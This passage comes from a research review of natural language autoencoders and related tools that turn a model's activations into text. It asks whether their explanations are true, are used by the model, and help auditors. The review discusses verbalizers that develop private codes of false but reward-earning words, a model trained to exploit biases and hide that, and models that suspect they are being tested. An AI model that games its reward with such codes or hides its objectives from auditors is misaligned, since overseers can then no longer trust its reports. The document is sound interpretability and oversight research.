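| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the explanation. The table shows that meaning matters more than exact wording, but it can't separate gist from detail, because a paraphrase keeps both and masking the content words removes both. The evidence for gist comes from combining the two experiments, which show that the content words matter a great deal together but specific claims rarely matter individually, as one would expect if many words convey the same theme.

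The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that the reconstruction reflects. In a control with topics known to be present in the activation, a method based on reconstruction scores recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This is a rough illustration because specific claims may be harder to detect than topics.

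Repetition probably hides the effect of some claims as well. If an explanation mentions trademarks in three places, changing one mention leaves the other two for the reconstructor to use. The threshold also excludes small but consistent effects. In Denamganaï's lineups, one false claim added 0.06° to the error, which lowers the cosine by only about 0.0004. The two studies use different scales, but an effect that small would almost certainly fall below even the lowest threshold.

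Careless edits cause errors in the opposite direction, making explanations seem more grounded than they are. Dingeto compared two models as editors, and one changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding material, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The reconstructor accounts for only part of the low share. After correction for chance, linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and gist with about 18%. Dingeto infers that most of the missing details are absent from the activation. Linear probes can't establish this, since they miss information stored in a more complicated form, but many of the details are at least hard to read from the activation.

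Dingeto tried two training methods that rewarded the verbalizer for grounding. Both raised the reward, but the share of claims grounded at the 0.05 threshold barely changed, going from 2.1% to 2.5% with one method and to 2.0% with the other. The verbalizer had apparently learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Stories with known facts

The audit measures whether the reconstructor uses a claim, so a tester still has to check whether the claim is true. To make that check exact, Dingeto generated short stories from a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. As the small target model processed each story, Dingeto saved an activation after the name, place and object had appeared. That activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hadn't reached them yet.

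The verbalizer and reconstructor were first trained on accurate descriptions of whole stories, then trained together to improve reconstruction. Their normalised scores were between 0.71 and 0.86 on a scale where mismatched pairs score zero, so the explanations easily passed a swap test with random donors.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. In the explanation, which scored 0.94, she is at a market with a mirror, and she later paints and finds a shell.

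| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The only true word contributed almost nothing, while three false words contributed a good deal. "Paint" had the largest effect, though it stands in for an activity that the activation can't contain. In the verbalizer's output, that word carried other information about the activation. "Shell" was a confabulation, both false and useless to the reconstructor.

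Dingeto calls false wording a private code if the reconstruction depends on it and only the verbalizer's training partner can use it. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with similar texts about a marketplace. The rate of grounded words exceeded the rate of true words by 0.30 to 0.80. This difference sets a minimum for how many words were both grounded and false:

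$$P(\text{grounded and false})\;\geq\;P(\text{grounded})-P(\text{true})$$

If 80% of the place names are grounded and 20% are true, at least 60% are grounded but false, even if every true name is grounded.

A code can arise without anyone rewarding false statements. Suppose an activation contains only a faint trace of the place, and the verbalizer happens to write "market" for one group of similar activations. The reconstructor trains on what the verbalizer writes, so it learns to associate "market" with that group. Writing "market" for those activations then earns a higher reward, so the verbalizer does it more often, even if the story contains no market. Dingeto did not trace the process in this detail, but it would explain why codes appeared under standard training.

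### Exchanging the reader

To test whether another reconstructor could use the false words, Dingeto swapped in one that had never trained on the pair's explanations. In the parts of the explanations that carried codes, the share of grounded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, but true claims remained grounded.

The independent reconstructor is probably not just worse at its job, because its use of true claims did not fall as well. Conventions that the two reconstructors shared from the sentence template could also explain the results, so Dingeto tested a reconstructor trained on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of facts. Its results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones.

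Swapping explanations can't detect a private code, because the same reconstructor reads both the matched and the swapped explanation, and it has learned to map "red" to legal text. A reader who hasn't learned the code has no reason to connect "red" with a legal activation, so for that reader the gap between matched and swapped explanations disappears. The table shows this with invented scores.

| Explanations of a legal text and a recipe | Swap gap, training partner | Swap gap, independent reader |
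|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "blue" | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| "Legal text" and "recipe" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Contract between two banks" and "recipe for onion soup", with the banks and the soup invented | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The banks and the soup in the last row are false details, but any reader of English can still use the explanations to tell a legal text from a recipe. Swapping the reader exposes private codes but doesn't detect false details like these, so the tester also needs to check the claims against the text.

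The new reader's independence also matters, because two reconstructors trained on the same verbalizer's explanations may both have learned its code. A reader that lacks the vocabulary for an accurate technical description could also make that description look like a code. True claims survived in Dingeto's test, which makes a lack of vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the result.

### Changing the target model's training

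Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model and leaves the NLA's training as it was. During the target model's own training, small linear classifiers read its activations at a chosen layer and have to predict selected facts about the text. The target model minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{classifiers}}$$

where $w$ sets how much the classifiers' errors count. This encourages the target model to keep the selected facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

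In the story experiments, independently trained probes could then read the selected facts perfectly, and the target model's language loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. For the story about Mia, the new explanation correctly named the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by about a third. It also named juggling correctly, but this must have been by chance, and changing that word had no effect.

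Dingeto argues that codes can't form under RECAP because the classifiers read the activation directly, not through text. That explains why the classifiers need no code, but the NLA trained afterwards still passes its information through text and could develop one. A more likely reason is that accurate words now help the reconstructor so much that the NLA gains little by giving them other meanings. This may not be the whole explanation either, because in one set of runs, selecting just one fact prevented codes for all the others. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the unselected facts and did not find out why they didn't.

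The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training with 64 selected words, which raised its loss by 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Of the words that a new verbalizer output, 44% were true, up from 6% without RECAP. But 78% were grounded at the lowest threshold, so at least about a third were still both grounded and false.

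Probes benefited more than the verbalizer. Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. These lowered the score about 87% less than random false words would have. A probe on the RECAP model still scored true words above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for the ordinary model (chance is 50%). The reconstruction score is therefore poor at detecting false words chosen to keep it high, but a probe can still detect them if the target model stores the relevant fact clearly.

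RECAP improved the probe's performance only on the selected words. Most of that improvement disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't make the explanations of an existing model more reliable. Nobody has tested it on a large model.

### NLAs that began with false explanations

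If reconstruction rewarded truth, an NLA that started with false explanations should learn to correct them. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, in an experiment that Denamganaï cites as consistent with his argument. They trained two NLAs that differed only in the summaries first used to train the verbalizer and reconstructor. For one, Claude wrote ordinary summaries. For the other, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text.

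They then trained both NLAs for reconstruction, and a judge model rated how well the NLAs' claims agreed with the text.

| Starting summaries | FVE after imitation | Final FVE | Plausibility after imitation | Final plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with false summaries almost caught up in reconstruction, but its claims were still about ten times less plausible. This NLA would also pass a swap test with random donors, since an FVE of 0.68 requires a strong connection between explanations and activations.

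The false summaries still contained useful information. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. In its summary, Claude falsely wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages, but it named the craft and correctly quoted the text's last word, "wheat". The last word may be especially important for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

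The reconstructor may also have learned patterns in the false claims. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages when explaining texts about crafts, a Portuguese village becomes a sign that the text is about crafts. Some of these signs would be obvious to any reader, while others might be useful only to the reconstructor paired with Claude. Giving the explanations to an independent reconstructor would help to distinguish the two kinds.

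The experiment doesn't cleanly test where reconstruction alone would lead. If Zhang and Turner kept the usual penalty, it held the verbalizer close to the false style it had just learned, which would have made correction harder. But the penalty can't explain the fall from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary NLA, since it would have pulled that verbalizer back towards its more accurate start. The fall suggests that the reward itself favoured other content over true claims. However, the result comes from one small target model, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude.

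### What the paraphrase test rules out

Denamganaï found that rewording a released NLA's explanations did little damage to the reconstructions. He had expected serious damage because he thought the NLA would have a private dialect. The median paraphrase by an outside model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worsened the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. The reconstructor could still match 91.7% of the explanations to the right activation out of 40, the same as before the rewording. This agrees with the small effect of paraphrasing in Dingeto's audit, and with the earlier paraphrasing and translation tests on Anthropic's NLAs.

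The result is good evidence against a code that depends on exact words, such as one in which "large" and "big" stand for different kinds of text. It is weaker evidence against a code that depends on meanings, because a paraphrase keeps the false meaning and so can leave the code intact. For example, if "this text is red" stands for a legal text, the reconstructor could decode the paraphrase "the document is crimson" the same way. Denamganaï's conclusion that the NLA's failures are not due to private conventions therefore goes further than this test supports.

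He also found that shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 15.2% of the distance to another account, about seven times as much as the median paraphrase. He concludes that any convention the pair shares concerns word order. But shuffling also destroys the sentences' ordinary English meaning, so it would damage reconstructions even in an NLA with no private conventions.

The results showed some sign of depending on the verbalizer's own choice of words. At the same amount of rewording, the outside model's paraphrases did more damage than substitutes to which the verbalizer assigned high probability, by 7.3% of the distance to another account ($p=0.041$). The outside model shares its original training with the verbalizer, so, as Denamganaï acknowledges, the two could have conventions in common that this comparison would miss.

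A more direct test is to give the explanations to a different reconstructor. Denamganaï reports that Anurin (2026) did this with released NLAs, passing explanations written for one model to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Another reconstructor can therefore use much of their information. The loss could come partly from private codes, but it could also reflect differences between the two target models.

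### Why the story experiments and the released NLA differ

The reconstructors start with very different knowledge in the two settings. In Anthropic's design, the reconstructor is a copy of the target model's lower layers, so words about recipes already produce activations related to recipes before the NLA's training begins. In the story experiments, the reconstructor was a separate language model that had to learn how words correspond to the activations of a tiny target model. Apart from the accurate descriptions at the start, little led it to connect "forest" with stories about forests.

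The form of the explanations also made codes easier to develop. The verbalizer in the story experiments had learned to fill five places in a sentence, two of them with facts that the activation couldn't contain. It had to fill those two places anyway, and any word it chose could become a signal. A released NLA instead writes several snippets of ordinary prose and can convey the theme of a text in many accurate or nearly accurate ways. The penalty on unusual writing also discourages new codes, and Dingeto lists no such penalty for the story experiments.

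The results for Pythia-160M suggest that the NLA's design matters more than the artificial stories. Pythia-160M had learned from ordinary text, but its NLA again used a fixed template and a separate language model as its reader. Without RECAP, 48% of the stated words were grounded and 6% were true, so at least 42% were grounded and false. Dingeto does not describe swapping the reader for this model, so some of these may be wrong words on the right theme rather than private codes.

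The difference may also be smaller than it appears, because the released NLA has not been given the test that revealed the codes in the stories. Researchers could train a new reconstructor for the same Qwen activations on accurate summaries alone, then repeat the claim-flip audit with both reconstructors. False claims that only the original reconstructor used would be evidence of a private code, while false claims that both used would more likely be wrong details that still convey the right theme.

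## Whether information in the state explains what the model does

An explanation can correctly describe information in an activation that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "It's Tuesday and I'm doing my homework. What is 17 plus 25?" The activation at the end of the message may well contain the day, in which case a verbalizer that mentions Tuesday is correct. Changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" changes both the activation and the explanation, but the answer is still 42.

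In the simplest possible model, the activation would be two numbers, $h=(s,d)$, with $s$ for the sum and $d$ for the day, and the output would be

$$y = 1\cdot s + 0\cdot d$$

Anyone who sees $h$ can read the day as easily as the sum, but changing $d$ cannot affect $y$. The day may still matter for another question, such as whether the library is open.

There are therefore three separate claims: that the explanation depends on the activation, that the activation contains the information, and that the model uses the information to produce its behaviour. A gap between matched and swapped scores is evidence of dependence. If the explanation also names the right day after every swap, and the verbalizer has no other way to learn it, the activation must contain the day. But a swap of explanations doesn't involve the model's answer, so it can't show that the model uses the day. To show that, a researcher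 has to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Predicting the effect of an edit to the prompt

Karvonen, who also led the original work on activation oracles, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict such changes in *Would this change your answer?*. In their automated procedure, CHIVE, a target model first answers tens of thousands of prompts 30 times each. Most of the prompts are real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge model checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

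In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

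The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 answers to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so leaving out changes between the two cutoffs removes many doubtful cases. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

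Claude Opus 4.8 then had to give the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle answered its questions about a chosen part of the transcript.
- An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features with short labels, listed the top 15 active features at each of up to 32 tokens.

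The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment.

None of the tools improved GPT-5.5's or Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions for either target model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. This was still true after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings.

The predictor did use the tools' outputs. In the randomNum case, the NLA's description of a random integer "between min and max" helped it see that the names were misleading. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or pointed to the wrong cause. Their outputs almost always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them, and the predictor could usually see both in the transcript anyway. A judge model found that the NLA outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

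The tools could fail this evaluation and still pass a swap test. If an NLA correctly describes the parameter names and the wrong range, its description would change to match when the state is swapped for one from another transcript, but it would add nothing to what the predictor had already read. A follow-up could give the predictor only a tool's outputs, without the transcript, and test whether it predicts better with outputs from the same case than with outputs from another. If it does, the tool supplies relevant information that the transcript had made redundant.

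In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the researchers describe the evaluation as a proxy for how auditors use these tools. Anyone who can run the model can settle a CHIVE claim by trying the edit, whereas auditors often need internal tools because they can't run such a check. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations. But the researchers don't find it encouraging that the tools failed to help with simple, checkable causes.

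*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, includes a commentary by one of the researchers on where internal tools might do better. A model may avoid causing harm because it suspects a test, and editing the prompt is not much use there because it is very hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone. The researcher still counts the result against the tools, because they could have helped in some CHIVE cases. In one, the order of a list decided the model's choice, which was not obvious from the transcript.

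Auditors often make claims about what a model believed, for example that it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, so it also implies a prediction about behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only.

### What the activation contains and the explanation leaves out

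The failure may occur because an activation comes from a single run, while the effect of an edit also depends on a run that did not take place. A smaller experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option. A model counted as swayed if the pressure made it switch to that option. Sood then trained simple classifiers on the words in the NLA explanations.

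On the survey questions, the classifiers recovered the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure, where measurable, with an AUC of at least 0.81. They did much worse at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer. The table shows the AUC for this last task, where 0.5 is chance.

| Kind of pressure | NLA explanation | Model's answer alone | Probe on the activation |
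|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a short biography prefers an option | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| "Most people" chose an option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no better than the answer alone, although a probe extracted more information from the same activations. The probe had an advantage because Sood trained it for this one question. It may also have detected something correlated with being swayed, such as the model's uncertainty. Even so, the activations contained useful evidence that was missing from the explanations, especially in the second row.

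Sood suspects that the training reward caused the failure on the survey questions. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one. However, Sood ran this check on different questions, about opinions a user had stated. On those questions, the explanations already predicted swaying with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92, perhaps because the set had only 32 distinct claims. An extra sentence may not help a reconstructor that already has the information, so the check doesn't explain that failure.

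### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Prompt edits show what affects a behaviour, but they change many activations at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edited explanation to change a single activation. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it normally completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA explanation already mentioned a rabbit.

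The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}})-AR(z_{\text{original}}),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At 0.5 and above, where the added vector is at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

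A swap test would have shown only that the explanation fits this activation better than others. The steering experiment also shows that steering the state along the direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the model's writing as predicted. This is evidence that the state at the line break can influence the rhyme.

The swap's success is weaker evidence about the verbalizer. Someone could have guessed the rhyme from the carrot, written an explanation by hand, edited it and perhaps obtained a similar vector from the reconstructor. The success also doesn't confirm the explanation's other claims, which included invented quotations. The added vector may also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general, without replacing a plan.

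A related test makes it less clear how much Opus 4.6 normally relies on this activation. The researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, instead of adding the difference, and the rhyme did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. Opus 4.6 may also hold the plan at other layers or tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate.

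Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another example to address the worry that steering simply promotes the edited word. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. This made odd answers more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The edit doesn't name an odd number, so simple promotion of the edited word is an unlikely cause. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through the public version of the model. A vector from an equally large edit to an irrelevant claim would also be a stricter control than a random vector.

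### Intermediate steps in competition mathematics

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), a study on the AI Alignment Forum, shows how much the choice of control vector matters. Gemma was asked for the smallest $n$ for which the numbers just below and just above $2^n$ are both composite. The right answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a simple test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561. When the author removed this mistake from the explanation and steered Gemma with the difference between the original and edited versions, Gemma gave the right answer.

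This result is only weak evidence that the explanation had identified the cause of the error. In 65 cases chosen as promising, steering with a vector from the problem's own explanation corrected 11 answers, and steering with a vector from another problem corrected 10. This is in effect a swap test of the steering vectors, and it shows almost no gap. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct the answer. The rhyme experiment is less open to this objection, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce "mouse".

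The study's main question was whether NLAs reveal the steps a model takes when it solves a problem without writing them down. The author had Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B immediately answer about 900 school-level competition problems. The author then used released NLAs to describe the activation at the last token before the answer.

The NLA's reconstructions were poor at this level of detail. For Qwen, the average activation over all the problems was closer to the real activations than the reconstructions were. Another test used variants of a single problem that differed in the price of a can of soup. For all three models, the average activation over these variants was closer to the real activations than the reconstructions were, so the reconstructions' FVE within this set was below zero.

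An NLA can have a negative FVE and still pass a swap test. Suppose that every reconstruction is wrong by the same vector $b$, so that $\hat h_i=h_i+b$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance between an activation and the mean. Ignoring the scaling of vectors to length 1, the average errors are

$$\text{matched: }\|b\|^2,\qquad \text{swapped: }\|b\|^2+2\sigma^2,\qquad \text{always guessing the mean: }\sigma^2$$

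If $\|b\|^2=1.5\sigma^2$, the FVE is −0.5, but swapped pairs still have more than twice the error of matched pairs. The soup problem was a milder case, in which Gemma's NLA clearly detected the changes in price even though its reconstructions were worse than the average. Qwen's NLA seemed not to detect them at all.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also invented explanations from the problem statements, without seeing any activations. A single invented explanation was usually worse than the NLA's, but the best of ten could match it in reconstruction. Choosing the best of ten requires the real activation, which gives Sonnet some help, but the choice supplies at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, of information. That is little compared with what it takes to describe a model's reasoning. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the NLA has recovered the model's reasoning steps.

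Judge models graded the content of the explanations. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45.

| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among other things | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
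| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The higher figures for right answers don't show that the NLA read the steps, because a verbalizer that can recover the problem and the answer can more easily invent a solution that leads to a correct answer than one that leads to a mistake. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B appeared to invent solutions in this way. When it received the activations over the problem text, it reliably wrote good solutions with the right answer, about as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong as when it hadn't. In the cases where the target was badly wrong, those solutions can't have described how it reached its answer.

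A low score doesn't prove that the NLA failed, either. The activations came from about two-thirds of the way through each model, where the model may not yet have reached an answer, and some answers may have been guesses with no steps to report.

An explanation may correctly report a step that the model doesn't use. For example, a model could attempt the problem afresh at every token, choosing a method at random and ignoring its earlier attempts. An explanation of the second-to-last token could then describe real reasoning that had no effect on the answer. As a test, most of the processing between the problem and the last token was hidden from the last token. This had a fairly small effect, so most of the relevant work seems to happen at the last token.

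### Explainers trained on the effects of interventions

The verbalizers in these experiments were not trained to report what a model uses. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind PersonaQA, trained explainers to do this. One of its three tasks used activation patching, the kind of swap inside the target model used in the study of confidence ratings. For example, the target model processes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes from France to Italy, the replaced activations carried information that the model uses.

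An explainer receives the original sentence, the token, the layers and the inserted activation, and predicts whether the output will change and what it will be. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain both themselves and each other. The target model stayed fixed, so a model explaining "itself" is a retrained copy explaining the original. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right about both whether the output changed and what it was.

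| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| Copy of the target, trained without the activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| Copy of the target with no training as an explainer | 5.0 | 3.2 |

For both Qwen and Llama, a copy of the model explained it better than the other model did, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Testing both directions matters because if Qwen were simply the better explainer, it would also have explained Llama better than Llama's own copy did.

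Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access to the model's own internals, but reading the inserted activation accounts for only part of it. Removing the activation lowered the copies' scores by only 4.1 and 3.4 points, and they still beat the other model, which was given the activation. A copy has another advantage because it can probably predict the target's usual answers, including its mistakes. Since the researchers balanced the data so that half the swaps left the output unchanged, an explainer could score around 50% by always predicting no change and giving the target's usual answer.

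The paper's main task is to describe which inputs activate a given direction in the target model. Results on this task suggest that the explaining model's similarity to the target matters more than whether it is the same model. Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar to those of Llama-3.1-8B, received a judge score of 77.0 for describing Llama-3.1-8B's features. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on the same task, and Qwen scored 70.3.

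Copies also did better at predicting whether a model's answer would change if the researchers removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. A copy of Qwen was right about Qwen 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on CHIVE's prompt edits also improved models' predictions about hints, although the training included no hint data. Both results show that models can learn to predict the effects of interventions, but not that a model's predictions come from inspecting its own state. The training also requires researchers to run many of the interventions first.

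### Using explanations to decide what to check

An auditor may find an explanation useful before anyone has shown that it is faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on the invented Oxford study. Its developers had also trained it to exploit the biases in that study and hide this. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

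Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The NLA did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because a simple search of that data quickly found the invented study. It mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

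These results are evidence that the NLA is useful, since a correct lead helps an auditor looking for the cause, whatever the lead's source. They don't show where the NLA's information came from, because the verbalizer's own weights already contained the story. The audited model also had a deliberately implanted motive, and CHIVE found no such benefit for behaviour that arose naturally.

NLA explanations also helped find a fault in training. When the early Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so "vodka" was not necessary for the behaviour. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

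Auditors also use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had an explanation that mentioned being tested, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote such a suspicion itself. Adding a vector associated with being tested made these explanations more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on the state, and some evidence that the state contains the suspicion. It doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did, which would require comparing the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion.

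Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using an NLA to suggest hypotheses and then checking them with other methods. They did this for a case in which Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although the calculation tool it had called returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that both numbers contributed to the answer but 491 contributed more. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.
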